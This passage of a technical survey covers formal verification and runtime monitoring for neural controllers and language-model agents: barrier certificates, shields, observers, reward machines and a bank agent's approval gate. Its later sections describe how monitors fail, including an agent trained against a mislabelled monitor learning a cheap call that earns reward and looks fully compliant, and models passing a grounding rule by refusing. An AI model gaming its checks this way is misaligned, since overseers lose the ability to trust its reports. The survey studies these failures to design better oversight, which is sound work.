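Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but it can't fall once it reaches zero, so the system never enters a state where B is negative. The polynomials behind Zhu and colleagues' shields serve the same purpose with the signs reversed. B can also be a neural network trained together with the policy. Training makes the conditions hold on the training examples, but someone still has to prove that they hold everywhere else.

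Prebet and colleagues applied the two-part argument to a car on a single lane with another car ahead or behind. Their proof about the model rules out collisions for a trip of any length, even when the reaction time and braking force vary within limits. They then examined two neural networks trained in the simulator that came with the case study, and found many states in which the networks violate the proved condition. They regard these as signs of problems in the training environment, which did not match the written specification. They used their own tool, NCubeV, for this check. Most existing tools could not have run it, because they accept only linear conditions and the condition for real braking distances is nonlinear.

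### How large a network a proof can cover

Henzinger and colleagues measured how long SEEV, a recent tool, took to check neural barrier certificates for one satellite approaching another. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity.

| Layers | Units per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | valid | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | valid | 253 seconds |
| 8 | 16 | none | stopped after 2 hours |
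| 16 | 16 | invalid | 6 seconds |

The largest network took the least time because a single counterexample disproves the property, while a proof has to cover every case. An engineer should therefore look for counterexamples first. Bensalem and colleagues recommend starting formal verification only when cheaper methods no longer find errors.

These networks are tiny, but checking a certificate is harder than checking a simple output property because it involves the satellite's motion as well as the network. Zheng and colleagues report that current methods can handle realistic networks, particularly those sized for control and perception. They cite proofs about image-processing networks and about an emergency braking system with a learned controller. Each result applies only to a stated set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one.

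Proving a property for all inputs is out of reach for language-model agents, and not only because the models are large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible emails of 500 tokens, and no simple range separates the harmless ones from those with planted instructions. Nobody has a formula for an output property such as "does not mislead the customer". A model that samples from its full output distribution gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so the claim that it never proposes a transfer to a stranger is false, however well it was trained. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of the people, websites and tools that respond to the agent.

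The code around the model avoids these problems. For the bank agent, a developer could prove the following about the gate:

```
for every recorded trace u and every text s:
    if the gate executes transfer(p, a) after the model outputs s,
    then u contains an approval for p from the last 24 hours
```

Because s can be any text, the proof does not involve the model's weights and still holds if the developer replaces the model. It is an ordinary software proof about a parser, a lookup and a comparison. Like the gate itself, it depends on correct labels and complete mediation.

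Zheng and colleagues recommend similar targets for robots and vehicles that use large models: the interfaces between components, the translations between data formats, and the monitors. They also suggest letting a model write programs or specifications that an independent checker accepts or rejects. The checker can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but they warn that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to express what its author wanted.

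### Checking that reality conforms to the model

A closed-loop proof, like a shield's guarantee, applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. A developer can't prove that a pump will never wear out, but a monitor can check whether the pump has behaved as modelled so far.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method for generating such monitors from the model, along with a proof that each monitor is correct. Their running example is another water tank. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills. To keep the level at or below a maximum m, the flow must satisfy:

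```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
```

At most ε seconds pass before the next decision, so the level rises by at most m − x and cannot exceed m. The model also assumes that the level changes at exactly the chosen rate and cannot fall below zero.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names two checks to make during a run. A controller monitor checks whether the model permits the chosen action. A model monitor checks whether the observed change in the state is consistent with the model. For the tank, the model monitor compares the new level with x + f·t, where t is the time since the last measurement. The following examples use a maximum of 100 litres and one second between measurements.

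| Level | Chosen flow | Level one second later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 94 | Both checks pass. |
| 90 | 12 | – | The controller monitor rejects the flow, because the limit is 10. |
| 90 | 4 | 96 | The model monitor reports a deviation, because the model predicts 94. |

In the last case the tank is still safe, but the proof no longer covers it. If both checks pass, the proof also covers the new state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the proof covers every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state, and the monitor has just confirmed that the new state is one of these.

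After a failed check, a simple controller with its own safety proof takes over. How much this helps depends on which check failed. A wrong command can be discarded before it reaches the valve, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) calls such violations recoverable. A deviation from the model has already had a physical effect by the time a sensor detects it. If the tank holds 99 litres, the controller chooses a flow of 1, and a faulty pump delivers 3 litres more than it should, the tank will reach 103 litres before the next measurement.

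Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the system's deviation from the model has a known limit and the engineer leaves a margin for it. Without a known limit, the monitor can still detect deviations at each measurement, but the fallback can only reduce the damage. Sensors also have errors, so comparing their readings exactly with the predicted level would raise alarms constantly. The model has to include the expected measurement error, which makes small deviations harder to detect.

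Prebet and colleagues show three ways to use the condition that the controller monitor checks. The system can test each action against the condition and switch to a fallback controller if the action fails. If the network assigns a probability to each action, a shield can choose the most probable action that meets the condition. An engineer can also prove offline that the network always meets it, as in the second part of the simple car argument. A successful proof makes the controller monitor unnecessary. The model monitor is still needed, because analyzing the network cannot reveal that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

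### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

Some assumptions can't be checked with a single comparison. For example, a proof may hold only for certain starting positions or noise levels, which the sensors reveal only gradually. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use a three-step method to estimate the probability that such assumptions hold.

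1. Verify the closed loop and write down the assumptions under which the proof succeeds.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and calibrate it on recorded runs. With good calibration, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which the monitor outputs 0.8.
3. Combine the outputs. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest way is to multiply their probabilities.

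Multiplying the probabilities is exact only if the assumptions are independent. Dependence matters little when both probabilities are 0.9, because the product is 0.81 and the true value must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. When both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true value can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with neural controllers. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins got stuck in about a third of the runs. In both, one monitor estimated whether the system's state was in the region covered by the proof, and another tested whether recent measurements were consistent with the model. The table shows how well the monitors' outputs distinguished runs that stayed safe from runs that failed. A score of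 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Model consistency | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.821 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but it was sometimes overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues grouped its outputs into ten ranges and found that, in the worst range, it overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both systems. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously eliminated this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision.

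They also prove an upper bound on the average calibration error of the product, under assumptions that include a form of independence. The bound is loose. It exceeds 0.5 with the errors they measured for the car's individual monitors, while the measured error of the product was 0.087.

The method works only if a broken assumption usually leads to a failure. This was true here, since only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the vehicle's runs stayed safe when the assumptions did not hold. If a proof succeeded only under needlessly strict assumptions, the combined monitor would raise alarms in many safe runs.

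### Checking a certificate only where the system is heading

If a certificate is too large to verify everywhere, an engineer can verify it during the run, in the region the system could reach next. Henzinger and colleagues justify this by noting that a grid with 100 points per axis has a trillion points in six dimensions, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100.

The monitor runs at each measurement. It requires a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not access to the policy.

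1. It calculates a cone that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead period.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next measurement.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero, which lies on the boundary of the certified region.
4. It checks the certificate's conditions around this point, one linear piece of the network at a time. In the two-input network, the halves x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2 are such pieces.
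5. It continues with neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If the conditions fail on any of them, it triggers a fail-safe.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate is valid along the system's path for a chosen time ahead, such as the time needed to stop a vehicle. The proof assumes that the cone contains the system's path and that each check finishes before the next measurement. The cone must extend two measurement intervals beyond the chosen time to allow for the time the check takes.

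They ran the monitor on the satellite from 323 random starting states. It never raised a warning for the two small certificates that SEEV had verified. The next table shows how many warnings it raised for the other two. One step is 0.1 seconds.

| Lookahead | 8 layers (SEEV ran out of time) | 16 layers (SEEV found it invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 80 steps | 26 | 31 |
| 120 steps | 63 | 68 |
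| 160 steps | 113 | 124 |
| 200 steps | 164 | 181 |

The monitor thus found violations in the certificate that SEEV could not assess in two hours. Each step took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. But the average does not rule out late checks, and Henzinger and colleagues note that checks take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where the cone crosses many pieces.

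A warning means the certificate is invalid somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite is about to leave the safe region. A longer lookahead leaves more time to react but causes more warnings. With the 16-layer certificate and a lookahead of 200 steps, the fail-safe would have taken over in more than half the runs. With a short lookahead, a satellite already close to the boundary may not be able to stop in time.

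### Shielding only the regions that the proof could not clear

An offline proof that fails for the whole input set may still succeed for most of it. Corsi and colleagues use this to reduce the time shielding takes. Their shield, which enforced 1,000 temporal-logic formulas, prevented all collisions in Particle World but made each episode 31 to 40 times slower. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the added time went into checking actions that were already safe.

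Verification-guided shielding divides the input set in advance and switches the shield off wherever the network is provably safe. A fast method based on sampling first splits the set into regions that are probably safe and regions with known unsafe inputs. Marabou, a verification tool, then tries to prove the network safe in each probably safe region. If it finds a counterexample, that region also counts as unsafe. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 small unsafe regions, too many to look up quickly during a run. Merging neighbouring regions shortens the list. A merged region can include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary, but it is never off where it is needed.

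The table shows the range over five policies for each task. "Slowdown" compares an episode with the same policy running without a shield.

| Task | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield | Share of steps with the guided shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 28.6% to 44.5% |
| Robot navigation without a map | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1.3% to 61.7% |

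The offline proofs took about two hours per policy for Particle World. For the robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped them to save time and relied on the sampling step alone. The robot results therefore show how much time the method can save, but with only a probabilistic guarantee. Even the guided shield made Particle World at least 13 times slower, which may be too slow for a real-time system. The developer also has to repeat the proofs whenever the network is retrained.

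The proof for each region must show that the network chooses an action the shield would have permitted, not just that the next state is safe. In the small tank with safe levels from 1 to 6, suppose the level is 3, the valve is open, and the network keeps it open. The level can rise to at most 5 in the next step, so if the proof covered only the next level, it would succeed and the shield would be switched off for this state. But at level 5 with the valve open, no action is certain to prevent an overflow.

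## Reusing a monitor as a specification

Engineers can derive a monitor from a formula, but they can also use an existing monitor as a specification. A deterministic monitor divides all traces into those that trigger an alarm and those that never do, so "this monitor never raises an alarm" defines which traces are allowed. A team with a working monitor can therefore give the same file to a model checker, a test generator, a shield synthesizer or a training procedure.

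For a monitor M with starting state q₀, let δ(q₀, u) be its state after reading the prefix u. Then M specifies the following set:

```
acceptable(M) = { σ : for every finite prefix u of σ, δ(q₀, u) is not an alarm state }
```

The definition works only if each prefix leads to exactly one state. If the same prefix could lead to either an alarm state or a quiet one, two tools could return different verdicts on the same trace.

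This set is always a safety property, because every excluded trace has a finite prefix that raises the alarm. A monitor generated from a formula can therefore specify less than the formula does. The monitor for (G ¬failure) ∧ (F success) specifies only G ¬failure, so a system that never fails and never succeeds would pass model checking against it. The monitor for "every request is eventually answered" has one state and accepts every trace.

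### One trace and all traces

Suppose the code around the bank agent allows only the following steps. The language model chooses what to request, but the code determines which event can come next.

| Workflow state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| draft | request | waiting |
| waiting | approval | ready |
| waiting | refusal | draft |
| waiting | timeout | ready |
| ready | transfer | draft |

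The timeout row is a programming error, because the workflow goes ahead with the payment when the user doesn't answer. The three-state approval monitor built earlier won't reveal this error on the log "request, approval, transfer", where it moves from "undecided" to "satisfied". A thousand logs from users who always answered would give the same result.

A model checker explores every pair of a workflow state and a monitor state that the two can reach together.

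1. From (draft, undecided), a request leads to (waiting, undecided).
2. From there, an approval leads to (ready, satisfied), a refusal leads back to the start, and a timeout leads to (ready, undecided).
3. From (ready, undecided), a transfer leads to (draft, violated).

The model checker returns "request, timeout, transfer" as a counterexample. If the engineer makes the timeout lead back to "draft", only five pairs remain reachable, and none contains "violated". Every step from these pairs leads to one of the same five, so no run of the workflow, however long, can raise an alarm.

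The proof covers only the workflow in the table. If the agent also has a shell tool that can reach the bank, the table leaves out an event, and the proof doesn't cover that event. The monitor doesn't need the table when it reads real events, so it is worth running in production even after the proof succeeds.

### Observers in the program's own language

*Synchronous Observers and the Verification of Reactive Systems* (Halbwachs, Lagnier and Raymond, 1994) applies this idea to control programs. A synchronous observer is a small program that runs in step with the system, reads its inputs and outputs, and sets a flag when they break a rule. The work developed around Lustre, a language whose industrial version is used in aviation. Engineers write the observer in Lustre too, so they don't have to learn a temporal logic.

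Halbwachs and Raymond's *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems* describes a system that must answer every `danger` signal with an `alarm` before the next `deadline`. The observer for this property stores one bit. A danger sets the bit, an alarm clears it, and a deadline that arrives while the bit is set counts as a violation. A second observer encodes the assumption that the environment never sends a deadline earlier than two cycles after a danger. The model checker Lesar explores the system and both observers together, ignores runs in which the environment breaks this assumption, and searches the rest for violations.

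Their code, read literally, doesn't quite match this description. The assumption observer checks for a danger in the previous two cycles but not in the current one, so it allows a danger and a deadline in the same cycle. A system that raises the alarm one cycle after each danger would therefore fail the check. A reader can easily miss such a slip, but a model checker would expose it with a very short counterexample. Halbwachs and Raymond also recommend running observers on examples to check that they express the intended rule.

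*The Versatile Synchronous Observer* (Rushby, 2014) shows how easily a formula can combine an assumption and a rule incorrectly. In the following trace, the environment breaks the assumption at step 4 and the system breaks the rule at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rule holds | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

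The formula G (assumption → rule) counts this as a violation by the system, because the assumption holds again at step 5. In the water tank example, an overflow could be attributed to the controller when a pump surge one step earlier caused it. Rushby's assumption observer instead keeps its flag false for the rest of the run once the assumption fails, and the rule observer ignores everything after that. He also recommends checking that the assumption can hold beyond the first step, because every system passes under an assumption that can never hold.

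Observers can also help engineers find assumptions they had not thought of. Rushby starts with an empty assumption observer and adds a condition for each counterexample that the model checker returns. He applied this to a safety design in which two identical controllers do the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. In one counterexample, a faulty component sent the two controllers different wrong inputs, and both happened to calculate the same output. Rushby suggests turning assumptions found this way into runtime monitors.

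A model checker can also report violations that cannot occur. Halbwachs and Raymond describe a train that is early when it is more than 10 beacons ahead of the clock and late when it is more than 10 behind. The basic version of Lesar ignores numerical conditions, so it treats being both early and late as a reachable state. They extended Lesar to detect contradictions between simple linear conditions, which rules out this state. A workflow model that omits payment amounts could produce similar false counterexamples.

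### Observers for signal temporal logic

Rules in signal temporal logic often refer to future time windows, so an observer may not be able to give a verdict immediately. *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues, 2023) presents a Lustre observer for each temporal operator and uses the model checker Kind2 to prove that each observer matches its operator's definition. It excludes formulas with one temporal operator inside another. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for operators with time limits.

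One example is a car that follows another car while it brakes to a stop. A gap of at least 6 metres counts as safe. The rule G[2,6] F[1,4] safe means that for each tick from 2 to 6, the gap must be safe at some point between one and four ticks later. The compiler creates a small observer for each starting tick.

| Starting tick | Ticks in which the gap must be safe at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 6 |
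| 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 5 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 to 9 |
| 6 | 7 to 10 |

The combined observer reports "true" once all five have detected a safe gap and "false" as soon as any window closes without a safe gap. In the simulation, the gap was safe when the last window opened, so the verdict came at tick 7 instead of tick 10.

The number of small observers multiplies with each level of nesting. A formula with three levels needed 65 observers but took only about 0.2 microseconds per tick. For an outer "always" without a time limit, the observer starts a new copy of the inner rule at every tick and reuses the memory of finished copies.

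Kenwright and colleagues ran eight observers on two simulated systems and checked the same observers with Kind2. The verdicts agreed in every case. But both systems, as described, have fixed starting values and no free inputs, so each can produce only one trace. The agreement shows that the observers behave consistently in both tools, but it doesn't test the main advantage of model checking, which is that it can cover every trace a system could produce. Testing that would require making the lead car's braking an input that Kind2 can vary.

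### Using a monitor's state in other rules

Spectra, which Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, describe, is a language for specifications from which software synthesizes a controller. It lets the author define a monitor and then use its current state in other rules. A version of the approval rule could look like this:

```
monitor boolean approved {
  ini !approved;
  trans approval -> next(approved);
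  trans !approval -> next(approved) = approved;
}
gar alw (transfer -> approved);
```

The keyword `ini` sets the starting value, `trans` describes each step, and `gar alw` introduces a guarantee that must hold in every state. The monitor `approved` becomes true one step after an approval, so a single event that counts as both an approval and a transfer no longer satisfies the rule. Other rules can use `approved`, for example to send a reminder only while it is false.

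Spectra translates a monitor into a variable that the controller sets, and the monitor's lines into guarantees that the controller must satisfy. To prevent several errors, Maoz and Ringert therefore require a monitor to be deterministic and complete and not to restrict any other variable.

If the author forgets the third line inside the monitor, nothing determines the value of `approved` when no approval arrives, so the synthesizer can set it to true whenever a transfer would be useful.

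Lines in a specification can conflict, leaving a variable with no possible value. Suppose the author wants each approval to cover only one transfer. They add a line that makes `approved` false after a transfer, and limit the line that preserves the old value to steps with neither a new approval nor a transfer. If a new approval arrives in the same step as a transfer, one line requires `approved` to become true and another requires it to become false.

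The synthesizer can avoid that contradiction by never making a transfer in a step when an approval arrives. The monitor then restricts transfers, although its author meant it only to record approvals.

Maoz and Ringert note that these requirements are difficult to check from the text of a monitor alone.

The monitor `loaded` was added to a Lego forklift's specification after an accident. The specification had not forbidden lifting cargo when the forklift was already carrying some, and the synthesized controller did so, destroying the lifting mechanism. `loaded` changes its value each time the lift motor acknowledges a completed action, and a new guarantee forbids lifting while `loaded` is true. This repair depends on reliable acknowledgements. If the acknowledgement of the first lift is lost, `loaded` stays false and the guarantee permits a second lift, which can cause the same damage.

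### Generating tests and shields

A monitor can also serve as a test oracle, deciding whether a test passes. Halbwachs and Raymond describe a tool, Lurette, that uses one observer as the oracle and another to generate realistic inputs. Lurette only has to run the system step by step, so the same approach would work for a neural network or a language-model agent.

Suppose the water tank holds 93 litres and the valve is open. The flow rates allow a level between 93 and 95 litres one second later. The tool picks a value in this range at random, gives it to the controller, records the new valve setting and runs the oracle. It then calculates the next range. The tool has to generate inputs during the test because each realistic level depends on the controller's last valve setting.

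Rushby uses observers to describe the tests an engineer wants. The observer raises a flag when a run is a suitable test. The engineer asks a model checker to prove that the observer never raises the flag, and the counterexample is the test. For a car's gearbox, a test generator first produced inputs that jumped from gear 2 to gear 4 to gear 1. Rushby added an observer that allowed changes of at most one gear, but the new test stayed in the same gear for long periods. When he also required a gear change at every step, a single test with 51 inputs met all the coverage goals.

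To synthesize a shield from a monitor, an engineer pairs each state of the environment model with each state of the monitor and marks a pair as unsafe if its monitor state raises an alarm. The synthesis algorithm described earlier can then calculate the winning region. At run time, the monitor must read the actions the shield executes, not the ones the policy proposes. Otherwise, a blocked transfer would put the approval monitor permanently in its "violated" state even though no money moved. If the monitor can never raise an alarm, every pair is safe and the shield never intervenes.

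### Training with a monitor's score

A reward machine is a monitor that outputs rewards for reinforcement learning. It is a finite-state machine that reads labelled events and assigns a number to each transition. A simple one for the approval rule could work as follows.

| State | On an approval | On a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| no approval yet | reward 0, move to "approved" | reward −1, end of the run |
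| approved | reward 0 | reward +1, end of the run |

The reward for the same transfer is −1 or +1 depending on earlier events, so the current observation may not be enough to predict it. Adding the machine's state to the observation gives the learner the missing history.

Elkoussy and Perez calculate a reward from the whole run instead. They use AgentLTL's compliance score, as in their tests of gates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 300 tasks built from 15 patterns of tool calls. For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and the training method reinforced attempts that scored above the average of their group. The reward was:

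```
0.5 × compliance  +  0.25 × correctness of the answer  +  0.25 × similarity to a reference run
```

Partial credit is useful when a model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 5%, all 16 attempts would fail about 44% of the time. A reward for correct answers alone would then score them all the same, but the compliance score can still rank them.

The following table compares the model before and after training.

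| Test tasks | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new values | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Trained patterns with optional extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Two patterns excluded from training | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained patterns with new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
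| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

Elkoussy and Perez highlight gains of 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on the two patterns excluded from training. With new tool names, accuracy rose by the same amount, but compliance rose by only 12.5 points. Each test set has 39 tasks, so the accuracy gain amounts to 15 more correct answers on each.

Training also reduced the model's average number of tool calls per task on the full benchmark from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, it often cycled through the tools without making progress. On benchmark patterns with no structural counterpart in the training data, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill instead of memorising procedures. Accuracy on one pattern, which combines nested loops with branches, stayed at zero.

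These results do not show how much the compliance score contributed, because the trained model is compared with the untrained model, and half the reward came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run. A comparison with a model trained only on correct answers would isolate the effect better. The experiment also used a single base model and tools that do simple arithmetic.

An agent can get a high compliance score and still commit a serious violation. If the approval rule were one of ten equally weighted rules, an agent that never asked for approval could still score 0.9. For a rule this important, a developer could set the whole reward to zero after any violation. The trained agent would still need its gate, because even a perfect score on 39 independent tasks would leave a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the violation rate for similar tasks and give no guarantee for other inputs.

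### Errors that every use inherits

Suppose the engineer repairs the workflow's timeout differently. When the user doesn't answer, the workflow goes ahead if the user has approved any payment earlier in the session. The agent can then pay a second person whom nobody approved. The model checker finds no violation, because the monitor accepts every transfer after the first approval. For the same reason, a test oracle based on this monitor passes these runs, a shield permits them and a training procedure rewards them.

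Training can also make a labelling error more harmful. If `confirm_for_deletion` is wrongly labelled as an approval, a monitor that only reads logs gives a wrong verdict whenever such a call occurs. But an agent trained with that monitor could learn to make the call before every deletion, since this earns the same reward as asking the user and takes less effort. If the developer evaluates the agent with the same monitor, the agent will appear fully compliant.

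To find such errors, the developer needs a check that does not rely on the monitor's labels. A person can read a sample of runs and decide whether the user approved each action. The developer can also compare the agent's log with records that the agent cannot create, such as clicks on a confirmation button.

A model can also satisfy a rule without doing anything useful. In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find functions and classes in 16 Python projects. Their rule required every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. When a stricter prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and supported. Most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because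 they name nothing that needs support. A model trained on this rule alone could earn the full reward by always refusing.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a language model that judged whether the tool outputs supported each answer. The judge found support for 6.4% of all answers, while 20.9% satisfied the rule. The judge can be wrong too, but a difference this large is a reason for a person to check the answers on which the two disagree.

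### Monitors learned from past runs

Writing a monitor takes work, so a developer might prefer to learn one from logs. Suppose the logs contain two acceptable sessions, "request, approval, transfer" and "request, refusal". Both are consistent with all of the following rules:

- No transfer happens without an earlier approval.
- Every transfer comes immediately after an approval.
- A session contains at most one transfer.
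- Every session starts with a request.

The bank may have intended only that approval come before payment. A learned monitor that also requires payment to follow approval immediately would raise an alarm when an agent checks the account number in between. More logs can rule out some accidental patterns, but not habits that all past agents shared. If past agents regularly made small payments without approval, the learned monitor may accept those payments.

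Logs of acceptable runs contain no examples of forbidden behaviour, so they are consistent with both a monitor that accepts every trace and one that accepts only the recorded traces. The learning method has to produce a monitor between these extremes, usually by selecting for simplicity, and the simplest machine may not match the bank's policy.

A rule taken from an example can require an order of calls that the task doesn't need. In the AgentLTL gating tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually answered correctly without following the order of calls in the reference run. Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules for real deployments, and warn that perfect compliance doesn't make a harmful procedure safe.

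A learned monitor is still useful for finding unusual runs that a person should review. It can also serve as a draft specification. Software can search for a trace on which the learned monitor and a handwritten one give different verdicts, just as it can for two formulas. For the bank agent, this search might return "request, approval, lookup, transfer".
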